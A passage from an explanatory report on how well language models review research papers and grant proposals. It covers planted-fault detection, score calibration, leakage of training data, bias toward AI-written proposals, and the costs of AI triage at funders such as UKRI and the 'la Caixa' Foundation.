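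### The planted-fault test

To measure fault-finding without relying on readers' impressions, Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4 plant 783 faults in 120 papers from AAAI's 2025 conference. The faults fell into five categories that matched the system's stages. An evaluation fault, for instance, might be a missing comparison with an existing method.

The full system and a model with a single prompt each reviewed every altered paper. An AI judge then decided whether each review had identified the planted fault. It accepted only explicit identifications that it could support with a passage from the review. When two people checked 40 of its decisions, they agreed that 39 were correct.

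| Type of fault | Number planted | Found with a single prompt | Found by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system did better in every category. Both methods did worst on significance, which survey respondents also considered the weakest area of the AI reviews. The final reviews also omitted some faults that earlier stages had found. The stage devoted to significance found 53.2% of the significance faults, but the final reviews mentioned only 44.8%.

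Many of the planted faults may not have deserved a mention. Two people independently examined a sample of 35 and agreed that 22 were real errors a reviewer should raise and that nine were too minor. They disagreed about the other four. For presentation and significance, they both accepted only three of seven faults. A good reviewer might ignore some of the planted faults, so 63.9% is a poor estimate of how many serious faults the system would catch.

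The test is better evidence that the staged system beats a single prompt, because both had to find the same faults. It doesn't show whether the system beats a human reviewer, since no humans took the test. Biswas and colleagues also didn't count how many false criticisms accompanied the correct ones.

### Useful, but less trusted

Most studies measure whether users found an AI review useful, and most users say they did. At AAAI, 53.9% of respondents called the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. In the survey by Liang and colleagues, 57.4% called GPT-4's comments useful. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports 92.1% for Google's PAT, which authors used before submitting their papers. These percentages don't form a trend, because the questions and the volunteers differed. Authors who are still drafting also have more reason to welcome criticism than authors awaiting a decision.

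A review can easily be rated useful, because one good suggestion among twenty can make it worth having if the author is free to ignore the other nineteen. Ratings of usefulness also don't measure how long it took to find the good suggestion, or whether a human would have offered something better.

Authors rate AI reviews less favourably when they compare them with human reviews. Leblanc and Picek (2026), in *To Trust or Not to Trust*, gave authors at two small computer-science venues a ChatGPT review, labelled as such, alongside their human ones (GPT-4o at one venue, GPT-5.2 at the other). Of 56 respondents, 83.9% found the AI review useful and 82.1% used at least some of it in the final version of their paper. But about 57% trusted it less than the human reviews, and only slightly more than half rated it at least as useful. Several complained that it judged a short report on a competition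 entry as if it were a full research article. Most respondents' papers had been accepted, so they had little reason to resent their human reviewers.

Biologists rated AI reviews less favourably. In *How do authors want to use AI for review?*, Lemberger, Mastboim and Rechavi (2026) showed authors a report from an AI tool called qed next to the human reviews of the same manuscript. The 109 authors who gave ratings preferred the human reviews for insight, detail, evidence and constructive advice, and rated the two about equally on clarity and politeness. The comparison put the tool at a disadvantage because its single report was set against the combined comments of typically three people. The authors also knew which report came from the AI. Two of the researchers founded qed, so they had no obvious motive to produce this result, but the third runs the service that supplied the human reviews.

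When the same survey asked how people would like to use AI reviews, the clear favourite was checking their own manuscript before submission. Few wanted a fast journal that relied on AI reviews under an editor's supervision. In both surveys, authors liked AI criticism most when they could decide what to do with it.

Li points out that authors at a journal must usually answer every comment. He describes an AI review with more than 30 bullet points and imagines the authors' despair at having to reply to each one. AAAI did not require point-by-point replies to its AI reviews. Li found no study of how AI reviews work when authors must respond to them.

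The 2027 conference will not settle this, because AAAI again lets authors choose whether to reply to the AI review.

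## Scores and recommendations for research papers

Review forms usually include a score as well as comments, and a language model generates the score the same way it generates words. It calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text, based on the paper and the instructions, and picks one. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of giving a paper a 6 and a 30% chance of giving it an 8. The average of many runs will approach 6.6. For a weaker paper with a 95% chance of a 6 and a 5% chance of an 8, the average will approach 6.1. A single run on each paper would probably give both a 6, so the difference wouldn't show.

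This may be why repeated scoring helps. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the average of 30 ChatGPT scores for an article correlates better with expert scores than a single score does. *Can Small and Reasoning Large Language Models Score Journal Articles* (2025) reports a similar gain from averaging five scores in all 16 contexts tested. Many studies still score each paper only once, which probably lowers the agreement they report.

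### Order, level and spread

Rank correlation ignores how close together the scores are, as well as how high. Take five papers:

| Paper | Experts' average score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 6.6 |
| B | 3.5 | 6.8 |
| C | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| D | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| E | 8.0 | 7.4 |

The model and the experts rank the five papers in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But if a conference accepts every paper that scores 6 or more, it would accept only D and E using the experts' scores and all five using the model's.

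An editor who has expert scores for earlier papers can correct this by giving the model's scores the same average and spread as the experts':

adjusted score = a × model's score + b

Here *a* is the experts' standard deviation divided by the model's, and *b* is the experts' mean minus *a* times the model's mean. In the example, *a* is 7.5 and *b* is −47.5, and the adjusted scores equal the experts'. The correction also multiplies the model's errors by 7.5. If the model had given paper C 7.3 instead of 7.0, the adjusted score would be 7.25 instead of 5.0, and C would rank above D. If the form allowed only whole numbers, all five papers would get a 7, and no correction could recover their order.

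*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* compares human and AI scores for 50 submissions to the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. Human reviewers gave an average score of 4.3, with a standard deviation of 1.9. GPT-5 averaged 6.8, with a standard deviation of 1.0, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human averages. Part of the wider human spread comes from reviewers disagreeing about the same paper. The papers' average human scores had a standard deviation of only about 1.25, so GPT-5's scores were less compressed than they first appear. Two open models, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-VL, averaged 7.9, and their rank correlations were close to zero, so adjusting their scores would not bring their rankings closer to the human one.

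AI models can give strong and weak papers nearly the same score. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), human reviewers gave average scores of 3.4 to clear rejections, 5.4 to borderline papers and 6.8 to clear acceptances. Two open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral-Large, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2 when they had only the text. If the models had already known the outcomes, their scores should have differed more between groups, so prior exposure to the papers can't explain the narrow range.

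A stricter prompt can fix the level without improving the order. Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, tried ten prompts with the model DeepSeek-V3.2 on 7,083 ICLR submissions from 2024. Four of them show the pattern:

| Prompt | Average difference from human score | Average size of error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper and review form | +1.46 | 1.58 | 0.38 |
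| Adds reviewing guidelines and advice to be selective | +0.20 | 0.94 | 0.39 |
| Also adds past scores and an instruction to mark down | +0.05 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| "Standard" prompt, with the form in a different order | +1.33 | 1.46 | 0.42 |

The third prompt almost matched the average human score but gave the worst ranking of the papers. A conference that chose a prompt by how closely its average score matched the human average would have chosen this one.

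Qin and colleagues also trained SciBERT, a much smaller model from 2019, to predict a paper's average human score from its text. On papers outside its training set, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the human scores. SciBERT had learned from thousands of scores at the same conference, while DeepSeek had only instructions. The result shows that a paper's text contains more information about its likely scores than DeepSeek's ratings captured, though not that SciBERT understands research. ICLR had published the reviews of these papers well before DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, so the model may have been trained on them, which makes its modest correlations even less impressive.

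### How outcomes leak

A model's score can match a decision because the decision was in the model's training data. ICLR posts its reviews, scores and decisions online, where AI companies can collect them for training. *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) compared models on their ability to pick out papers that ICLR accepted in 2024. The best was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ran to October 2024, after the decisions, so it may have been trained on them. It was also newer than the other models, so it may simply have been more capable.

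A model can also learn the outcome from a web search or from the manuscript itself. An accepted paper may carry a notice of publication, and the faults that reviewers criticised have often been fixed in its final version. Telling a model to ignore what it knows is not a reliable safeguard. *BioStudyBench* (2026), a test of AI on biomedical research, cites evidence that models still recall memorised results after such an instruction, so it uses only papers that appeared after the models' training data ended.

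The 50-paper comparison with GPT-5 avoided all these problems. The researchers collected the versions of the manuscripts that reviewers had seen and switched off web search, and GPT-5's training data ended about a year before the papers were submitted. Its estimate of 0.60 is therefore one of the cleanest available, but with so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.75.

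### Three models at ICLR 2026

*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 on 300 ICLR submissions. A third had been rejected, a third accepted for a poster session, and a third accepted for an oral presentation, which ICLR reserves for very few papers. The researchers matched the groups by topic so that a model could not do well just by favouring popular subjects. Each model reviewed every paper once, with the same prompt, and scored it from 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 meaning marginally above the acceptance threshold. The table gives median scores.

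| Reviewer | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, averaged for each paper | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models gave accepted papers significantly higher scores than rejected ones, but the providers differed greatly in practice. If the conference had followed Gemini's scores literally, it would have accepted at least half of the papers it rejected. Gemini gave 16 of the rejected papers an 8, the score for a good paper that deserves acceptance. GPT-5.4 and Claude did not differ significantly from the human reviewers on rejected papers and posters, but they scored oral papers lower. Human reviewers used both 0 and 10, which none of the models did.

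A model's scores run higher or lower depending on which company made it. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 gave papers from two past ICLR meetings scores about half a point lower than human reviewers did, while most other models gave higher scores than the reviewers. The reviews of those papers were already public, so some of the models may have been trained on them.

None of the three models separated oral papers from posters, but this is weak evidence that models can't recognise outstanding work. Each human score is an average across several reviewers and can take values such as 5.33, while each model gave a single score from only six options. The conference also used the human scores to help choose the orals. Human committees barely agree on the top papers either, as the second NeurIPS experiment showed.

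The test was easier than real reviewing in other ways. Half of the accepted papers in the sample were orals, compared with about 4% of accepted papers in the full set of submissions the researchers collected, so the accepted group was unusually strong. The models could not have known the outcomes, because their training data ended before the submission period and web search was off. But the researchers had to remove decision notices from the PDFs, which suggests that the accepted papers were final versions that the authors had improved after review.

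The models and humans also stressed different faults. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez sorted the criticisms into 14 themes. Both groups often raised weak evidence, gaps in theory, unclear writing and limited novelty. The models more often criticized a paper for not comparing its method with enough existing ones, while humans more often asked how much computing power the method needed. An author who used a model to prepare for peer review might therefore run extra comparisons and still be unprepared for a question about computing power.

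### Do scores predict acceptance?

A common measure of how well review scores separate accepted from rejected papers is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports AUCs for a larger sample from the same conference, 8,015 papers that had received both AI-written and human-written reviews. The AUC was 0.71 for the AI scores and 0.82 for the human ones. On papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the AUCs were closer, at 0.75 for AI and 0.80 for human scores. Reviewers appear to have submitted these AI reviews to the conference, in which case the model wrote them before any decision was made.

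*Style over Substance?* (2026) used a different measure: it rescaled scores on 504 papers to run from 0 to 1 and calculated how close each reviewer came to the average of the other human reviewers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closer than a typical human (0.882 versus 0.835), but GPT-5.5 (0.811) and Gemini 3.5 Flash (0.791) did not.

A reviewer can do well on this measure by staying near the average. In the sample of 50 papers from the same conference, a program that gave every paper the average human score without reading it would be off by about 1 point out of 10. That is about 0.90 on this measure, higher than both Claude and the human reviewers. Claude's scores did contain some information about the papers, since they predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.71, compared with 0.5 for the program. Reviews of these papers went online in late 2025, so the newer models may have trained on some of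 them.

### Economics and social science

Outside computer science, the most direct comparison of scores comes from The Unjournal, which pays experts to evaluate working papers and publishes their ratings. *Just Ask the Model* gave GPT-5 Pro the experts' rubric and 60 papers in economics and social science. The model had to write an assessment of about 1,000 words before giving any score. The experts and the model rated each paper as a percentile among recent serious research in its area. The agreement figures cover 45 papers.

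GPT-5 Pro's overall ratings had a rank correlation of 0.52 with the experts' average. Adjusting for the averaging lowers this to 0.44, almost the same as the 0.43 between two experts. A perfect judge would have a correlation of about 0.66 with one expert, according to the ceiling calculation for imperfect reviewers.

This comparison is less conclusive than it looks, because the plausible range for the human figure runs from 0.13 to 0.66, and a plot of all 45 pairs of experts in the same study gives 0.38. The Pearson correlation, which reflects how far apart scores are as well as their order, was 0.34 between the model and the experts' average, compared with 0.57 between two experts. GPT-5 Pro tended to score papers closer to the middle when experts rated them very high or very low, and those are the papers an editor most needs to identify. It also rated papers 6.4 points higher than the experts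 did on average.

Agreement varied greatly by criterion:

| Criterion | Rank correlation between two experts | Rank correlation between GPT-5 Pro and the experts' average | GPT-5 Pro's average minus the experts' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 0.43 | 0.52 | +6.4 |
| Claims and evidence | 0.40 | 0.39 | +4.0 |
| Methods | 0.36 | 0.54 | +4.5 |
| Advancing knowledge | 0.18 | 0.46 | +7.9 |
| Logic and communication | 0.23 | 0.28 | +9.6 |
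| Open science | −0.03 | 0.13 | −17.0 |
| Global relevance | 0.13 | 0.43 | +6.1 |

The widest gap was on open science, which covers practices such as sharing data and code. GPT-5 Pro scored papers 17 points lower than the experts did, perhaps because it had only the PDF and could not look for the data elsewhere. The experts also disagreed with one another on this criterion, so the low correlation is weak evidence about the model, but the gap in scores is too large to dismiss. On claims and evidence, GPT-5 Pro fell below the human baseline even though being compared with an average gave it an advantage.

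The model did surprisingly well at scoring papers on advancing knowledge. After the same adjustment, its correlation with a single expert would be about 0.36, twice the correlation between two experts.

Leakage from training data is a serious concern. GPT-5 Pro's training data ended in September 2024, so it could have included many of the working papers, which date from 2017 to 2025, and some of the experts' verdicts, which The Unjournal posts online. The model could not search the web during the test and was instructed to disregard authors, institutions and publication history, but such instructions don't reliably stop a model from using what it has memorised.

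### Novelty

Judging whether a method is new requires knowing what others have already done, not mostly just reading the paper, as when judging whether it works. *NovBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested judgments of novelty separately on 1,684 papers from EMNLP 2023, a conference on language processing. A model received only the sentences from each introduction that described the paper's contribution, about five per paper, and wrote positive, neutral and negative comments on the paper's novelty. A program then compared these comments with what the human reviewers had written.

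Coverage here is the share of the humans' novelty comments that closely resemble one of the model's. A second measure compares the mix of praise and criticism. If 60% of the human comments are positive, 20% neutral and 20% negative, and the model's shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, the differences add up to 40 points. Half of that is 20 points, so the model scores 0.80. These are the results when the prompt contained no examples:

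| Model | Coverage | Match in the mix of comments |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 0.23 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.21 | 0.60 |
| SEA-S, a small model trained on peer reviews | 0.26 | 0.72 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that current models have a limited understanding of novelty. The low coverage is hard to interpret because the test has no human baseline for it, and human reviewers of the same paper also often raise different points from one another.

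Another odd result is that GPT-3.5, the oldest model in the table, beat GPT-5 on both measures. With two worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3.5 matched the human mix of comments better than any other model under any prompt. Scores on the test seem to depend at least as much on writing like a typical reviewer as on knowing what is new. When the researchers gave GPT-5 the titles and abstracts of five related papers, its mix came much closer to the humans' (0.65), but its coverage hardly changed (0.17). No model could check a paper's claims against its full text or the wider literature.

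Most of the models came out after EMNLP 2023, so their training data could have included its public reviews. The researchers looked for signs of this. GPT-3.5 predates the conference and still did well, models could not continue sentences from the reviews, and rewording the input changed GPT-4o's results only slightly. These checks make memorisation an unlikely explanation for the results, although a review can influence a model that can't recite it.

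In a finance study, *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, Lu, Luo and Yu (2026) compared GPT-4o's scores with later publication instead of reviewers' comments. They had the model score 276 papers from 2024 conferences, then checked which of them one of the top three finance journals published within two years. The overall scores varied little, with an average of 81.9 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 2.4. Even so, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 44% higher chance of publication, or 2.9 percentage points on a base rate of 6.5%.

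The separate scores for correctness and clear writing predicted publication, but those for originality and significance did not. Adding a well-known referee guide that stresses the importance of a contribution did not help. The newer GPT-5 showed a similar split. Lu and colleagues conclude that models can assess the correctness of research but not its importance.

That conclusion is too strong for the data, since only 18 of the 276 papers reached a top journal. GPT-5's significance score was positively related to publication, and the estimate is so imprecise that the true effect could be as large as the one for correctness. The Unjournal's experts also agreed fairly well with GPT-5 Pro about which papers advance knowledge, though leakage may partly explain this.

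The finance researchers handled leakage more carefully. None of the papers had been published when GPT-4o's training data ended. The researchers also asked the model whether each paper had been published, and it gave a don't-know answer for 90% of them, even with the authors' names. GPT-5's training data ended later, so they removed two papers that were already submitted or online by then and whose journals GPT-5 could name.

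### When models agree with one another

Keeping only the verdicts that several AI models share makes their scores more trustworthy only if the models make different mistakes. *LitReview Arena* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a good test of this, although the manuscripts were literature reviews, which summarise research on a topic, and the judges chose between drafts instead of scoring them. The researchers recruited 105 people with experience of writing papers about AI, who compared pairs of anonymous drafts on topics they knew. People wrote some of the drafts, and nine AI systems wrote the others. Qwen3-235B then judged 500 of the same pairs, and the researchers used a second model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to check its consistency.

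On overall usefulness, Qwen's choices agreed with the experts' 61% of the time, counting a neutral expert verdict as half an agreement. The two AI judges agreed with each other 75% of the time. If both were right 61% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, they would agree on only about 52% of the pairs (0.61² + 0.39²), so they must share many mistakes. The experts agreed with one another 86% of the time, so the question had an answer that informed people could recognise.

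The experts' and Qwen's leaderboards differed mainly in where they placed the human drafts. Experts ranked them first out of ten, and AI drafts won only 23% of the decisive contests against them, but Qwen ranked them eighth. Qwen put the nine AI systems in nearly the same order as the experts did, with a rank correlation of 0.97, so a test that included only AI drafts would have made it look like an excellent judge.

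Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI judges share a preference for fluent, polished text and give too little weight to how well a draft organises its field. Memorised verdicts can't explain the agreement, because the experts' votes were new, though the models had probably trained on some of the published surveys that supplied the topics. A third model with the same preference would have added another vote against the human drafts. Showing the judge examples of expert decisions on similar drafts helped more, bringing its verdicts on overall usefulness much closer to the experts'.

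## Scores and triage of grant proposals

Grant reviewers have no results to check, so they must estimate whether a plan will succeed and whether the answer would be worth the money. A project's outcome doesn't fully show whether reviewers judged the proposal well. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a reasonable vaccine idea that researchers must abandon because of unexpected side effects.

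Proposals also contain material that papers don't. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* that reviewers must weigh budgets, timetables and national benefit along with the science. Reviewers usually know who is applying, so a prestigious name can sway them.

Judging feasibility can also put poorly studied subjects at a disadvantage. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, compare a plan to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers, for which no dataset exists, with a similar plan for English, where the data are ready. A panel can reasonably call the English project more feasible. But if panels always decide this way, the smaller language stays poorly studied because it was poorly studied before. An AI reviewer that learns from past awards would probably favor the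 same kinds of projects.

Few researchers have tested AI on proposals, because proposals contain unpublished ideas and funders rarely release the rejected ones. Some funders also restrict reviewers' use of AI. *AI’s Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, reports that the NIH bans the use of generative AI to write critiques of applications, and that the US National Science Foundation forbids reviewers to upload proposals to unapproved tools. Most tests have therefore used open-weight models, which researchers can download and run on their own secure computers. These are usually smaller and weaker than the best commercial models, so the results probably understate what AI could do by December 2026.

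### Six models and 2,267 UK applications

Thelwall and colleagues tested six open-weight models on 2,267 applications to UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the UK's main public research funder. The applications came from four 2023 calls with no set topic, two from UKRI's engineering and physical sciences council (EPSRC) and two from its economic and social research council (ESRC). The models were four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, plus DeepSeek R1 32B and Qwen 3 32B. They ran in a secure, UKRI-controlled environment without internet access.

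Each model scored each proposal five or ten times, with slightly different wording in the prompt, and the researchers averaged the results. The prompts contained UKRI's assessment criteria. But the models saw only the sections on the project's vision and approach, not those on the team, costs or ethics, which probably lowered their agreement with the experts.

UKRI's process produced two sets of human scores. Outside reviewers first scored individual proposals from 1 to 6. Funding panel members then scored the shortlisted proposals from 0 to 10 before meeting to discuss them.

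The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had an average rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' mean scores and 0.17 with the panellists' mean scores. The table compares the model with individual experts.

| Call | Gemma and one reviewer | Two reviewers | Gemma and one panellist | Two panellists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPSRC 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| EPSRC 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.49 |
| ESRC 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
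| ESRC 2 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |

Gemma was somewhat worse than one human reviewer, and both were far from perfect. Gemma's scores correlated at 0.19 with those of individual reviewers, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Gemma's correlation of 0.26 is with the average of several reviewers, so it is not comparable with the 0.24. If reviewers' errors are independent, a reviewer who correlates at 0.24 with one colleague would correlate at about 0.34 with the average of three, and a perfect judge would reach about 0.70 by the ceiling calculation.

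Thelwall and colleagues also calculated how often Gemma would pick the better of two proposals, taking the reviewers' average as correct. They used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation based on pairs:

share of pairs in the right order = (1 + tau) / 2

Tau ranged from 0.15 to 0.22 across the calls, so Gemma would put two proposals in the right order 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

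Like most models that score papers, all six gave higher average scores than the reviewers and used a narrower range. Gemma's averages ranged from 4.6 to 4.9, compared with 4.1 to 4.4 for the reviewers, and its scores had roughly a third of the spread of theirs.

### Why panellists agree more than reviewers

Panellists agreed with one another much more than reviewers did, even though they scored only shortlisted proposals, whose narrower range of quality would normally lower agreement. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that panellists interpret the scale more consistently. This is plausible because each panellist scores many proposals from the same call, while an outside reviewer may see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

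Another likely reason is that panellists read the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own. Two panellists who see that three reviewers disliked a proposal will tend to mark it down, even if neither would have found the weakness alone. The panellists' 0.38 therefore does not measure independent judgment.

Comparing Gemma's 0.14 with the panellists' 0.38 is unfair because Gemma was not given the reviews that the panellists had. A better test would give it the same reviews before asking for a score. Gemma might then agree with panellists much more closely, but it could do so by copying the reviewers, and the funder would still need the reviews.

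### Swedish fellowships from 1994

An older set of proposals gives similar results. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had several open-weight models score 142 applications for medical research fellowships from 1994, after removing personal information and translating the Swedish ones into English. The applications came from a set made famous by a study of sexism in peer review and were obtained under Sweden's law on public access to official documents. The prompt repeatedly mentioned the year so that the models would not penalise the research for being out of date.

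The highest correlation with the experts' average was 0.33, again for Gemma 3 27B, using only the title and summary. With the full text, the figure was 0.24. The correlation between two expert panels was 0.62, and Sandström and Thelwall put the best AI result at about 56% of that. The panel correlation is based on only 26 proposals that two panels scored, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. Individual experts would probably agree less than panels do.

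Sandström and Thelwall call the models' scores pattern-based guesses because the models did about as well without the main text. A good summary may contain most of what matters, and an expert might also score proposals well from it. But details of method and timing are mostly in the main text, and the models gained nothing from reading it, which suggests that they may judge feasibility poorly.

The models also had to rate the applicants' competence without knowing who they were. Experts in a small field such as Swedish medicine may have known many of the applicants, and that knowledge matters a lot in judging fellowship applications.

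### Which planted faults AI catches

A score doesn't show whether a model has detected the faults in a plan. Thorne and colleagues tested detection by planting faults in six EPSRC proposals from one university's computer science school. They designed 42 faults of six kinds, such as an inflated budget, an impossible timetable or the removal of a key team member.

They had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B review the proposals in three ways:

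- In a single pass, the model read the guidelines, the call and the whole proposal at once.
- In the section-by-section method, it reviewed four groups of related sections separately.
- In a simulated panel, five copies of the model played different characters, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. They wrote reviews and ranked one another's work, and a chair then combined the results.

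Three other models judged by majority vote whether each review had criticised the planted fault. The table shows the rates at which reviews clearly criticised it, calculated from the published counts.

| Kind of fault | Single pass | Section by section | Simulated panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit with the call | 35% | 53% | 32% |
| Funding | 26% | 36% | 25% |
| Timeline | 21% | 27% | 14% |
| Impact | 4% | 30% | 4% |
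| Team competence | 7% | 11% | 7% |
| Clarity | 1% | 15% | 2% |
| All | 15% | 28% | 14% |

The simulated panel did no better than the single pass, although it used far more computation. All five characters were the same model with different instructions, so they probably missed the same things. Splitting the proposal up worked better, as it did in AAAI's staged system for reviewing papers. It helped most with impact, where detection rose from 4% to 30%.

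Scoring section by section also made the scores more stable. When the model scored the same versions of the proposals repeatedly, real differences between versions accounted for about half the variation in the section-by-section scores. They accounted for only 14% with the single pass and 11% with the panel, so an applicant's score from either method would depend largely on luck.

The high rate for fit with the call is less impressive than it looks. Thorne and colleagues created these faults by altering the funder's call document and leaving the proposal unchanged. Calls are public and follow a familiar pattern that the model had probably learned in training, so an odd new requirement would stand out. Proposals are confidential, so the model had no such pattern to compare them with.

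The failure to detect unclear writing is the most worrying, because vague and unexplained passages were among the most common concerns of the experienced EPSRC reviewers whom Thorne and colleagues consulted. No version of the AI reviewer objected when an acronym's explanation was removed. Language models are good at guessing what an unclear passage means, so they miss problems that would confuse a person. But some of the planted clarity faults were subtle, and no human took the same test, so nobody knows how many a real panel would have caught.

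Thorne and colleagues also compared AI reviews with the original expert reviews of two of the proposals. Most of the AI criticisms were valid, but many concerned compliance issues such as data protection, which experienced reviewers tend to consider too minor to raise with a panel. The experts spent more of their reviews on whether the project as a whole deserved public money.

### A preference for AI-written proposals

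Applicants now use AI to write proposals, which creates a problem if funders also use AI to score them. Liu and colleagues studied this with eight projects in physics, astrophysics and cosmology. For each project, a graduate student or postdoctoral researcher who worked on the topic wrote a one-page plan. Mid-2025 versions of ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same title, background and goal. Four senior researchers and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT Pro 5.5, then scored all 32 plans from 1 to 5 without being told who wrote them.

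| Reviewer | Average for human-written plans | Average for AI-written plans |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 3.52 | 3.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.59 | 4.47 |
| ChatGPT Pro 5.5 | 3.47 | 4.41 |

Human reviewers rated the AI-written and human-written plans equally, while both models scored the AI-written plans almost a point higher. Both models gave their highest scores to plans by ChatGPT, so they were not favouring their own company's work. Using the models' scores to shortlist plans like these would mainly eliminate people who wrote their own.

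The gap was widest for clarity and structure, where the models gave AI-written plans nearly full marks, and narrowest for the choice of methods. This suggests that the models favor a certain style of presentation, as Qwen favored polished text when judging literature reviews. Both models also correctly identified whether each plan was written by a human or an AI. This might have influenced their scores, but the gap remained when ChatGPT scored the plans before judging their authorship.

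Another explanation is that the models applied the scoring guide more literally than the human reviewers did. The guide rewarded precise lists of datasets, software and risks, and AI-written plans contained many of them. The reviewers had the same guide but seem to have cared less about complete lists.

The experiment was small, and its one-page plans were much shorter than normal proposals. The human authors were not competing for money, and some wrote thin plans. The human reviewers preferred the human-written plan in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written plan in all eight. If funders used AI reviewers with this preference, applicants would have a strong reason to let AI write their proposals, which might also make the proposals less distinctive.

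### How many good proposals a weak triage discards

Funders are considering AI because they have too many applications. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. The Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?* covers schemes where applications have grown by 14% to 142% since the launch of ChatGPT. The institute's researchers think AI caused much of this growth.

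Triage, an early sort that removes the weakest applications before full review, would reduce the work. Its cost depends on how many good proposals it removes by mistake, which a simple model can estimate. Assume that:

- a funder receives 1,000 proposals and can pay for 200, close to UKRI's recent award rate of 19%;
- the 200 fundable proposals are those that would get the highest average scores from reviewers;
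- AI scores and expert scores both follow a bell curve, and their rank correlation is 0.26, as for Gemma 3 27B;
- the AI rejects the lowest-scoring proposals, and nobody checks its decisions.

With both scores measured in standard deviations from their averages, the relationship is:

AI score = r × expert score + √(1 − r²) × random error

A rank correlation of 0.26 corresponds to an r of about 0.27. The average fundable proposal has an expert score 1.40 standard deviations above the mean, so its expected AI score is only 0.38 standard deviations above the mean (0.27 × 1.40). If the AI rejects the lowest-scoring fifth of proposals, the cut-off is 0.84 standard deviations below the mean, and random error puts about one in ten fundable proposals below it.

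| Who does the triage | Fundable proposals lost if it rejects 200 | Fundable proposals lost if it rejects 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random rejection) | 40 | 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21 | 70 |
| One human reviewer | 16 | 60 |

Rejecting 200 proposals this way would save 600 reviews, at three per proposal, and lose 21 of the 200 best. Rejecting half would save 1,500 reviews but lose more than a third of the best. A single human reviewer would do only slightly better, so how many proposals are rejected matters more than whether this model or one person chooses them.

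The real damage might be smaller, because the funder would still award 200 grants and many of the replacements would be nearly as good as the proposals they replaced. The calculation also treats the reviewers' average score as correct. If the reviewers' errors are independent of each other and of Gemma's, Gemma's scores correlate better with true quality than with the reviewers' scores, and the losses fall to about 14 and 56. But a preference for AI-written text would concentrate the losses among certain applicants, and a single correlation wouldn't reveal that.

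Some funders already choose at random among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI scores might replace the lottery, since even a weak ranking should pick slightly better projects than chance. But unlike a lottery, AI scoring could favor certain writing styles, and applicants could tailor their proposals to it.

### Human checks at the "la Caixa" Foundation

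The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish charity, receives 500 to 700 applications a year for its main biomedical programme and funds about one in twenty. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the foundation screens them. Three small language models, trained on earlier proposals and their review scores, each sort a new proposal into a top, middle or bottom class without writing a critique. If all three choose the bottom class, two experienced reviewers briefly check the proposal, and either can send it on to full review.

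In 2022 the foundation tested the system without acting on its results, so every proposal still received a normal review. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals for rejection, and the human reviewers reinstated 30. None of the reinstated proposals reached the interviews, but one of the 86 that the reviewers agreed to reject won funding.

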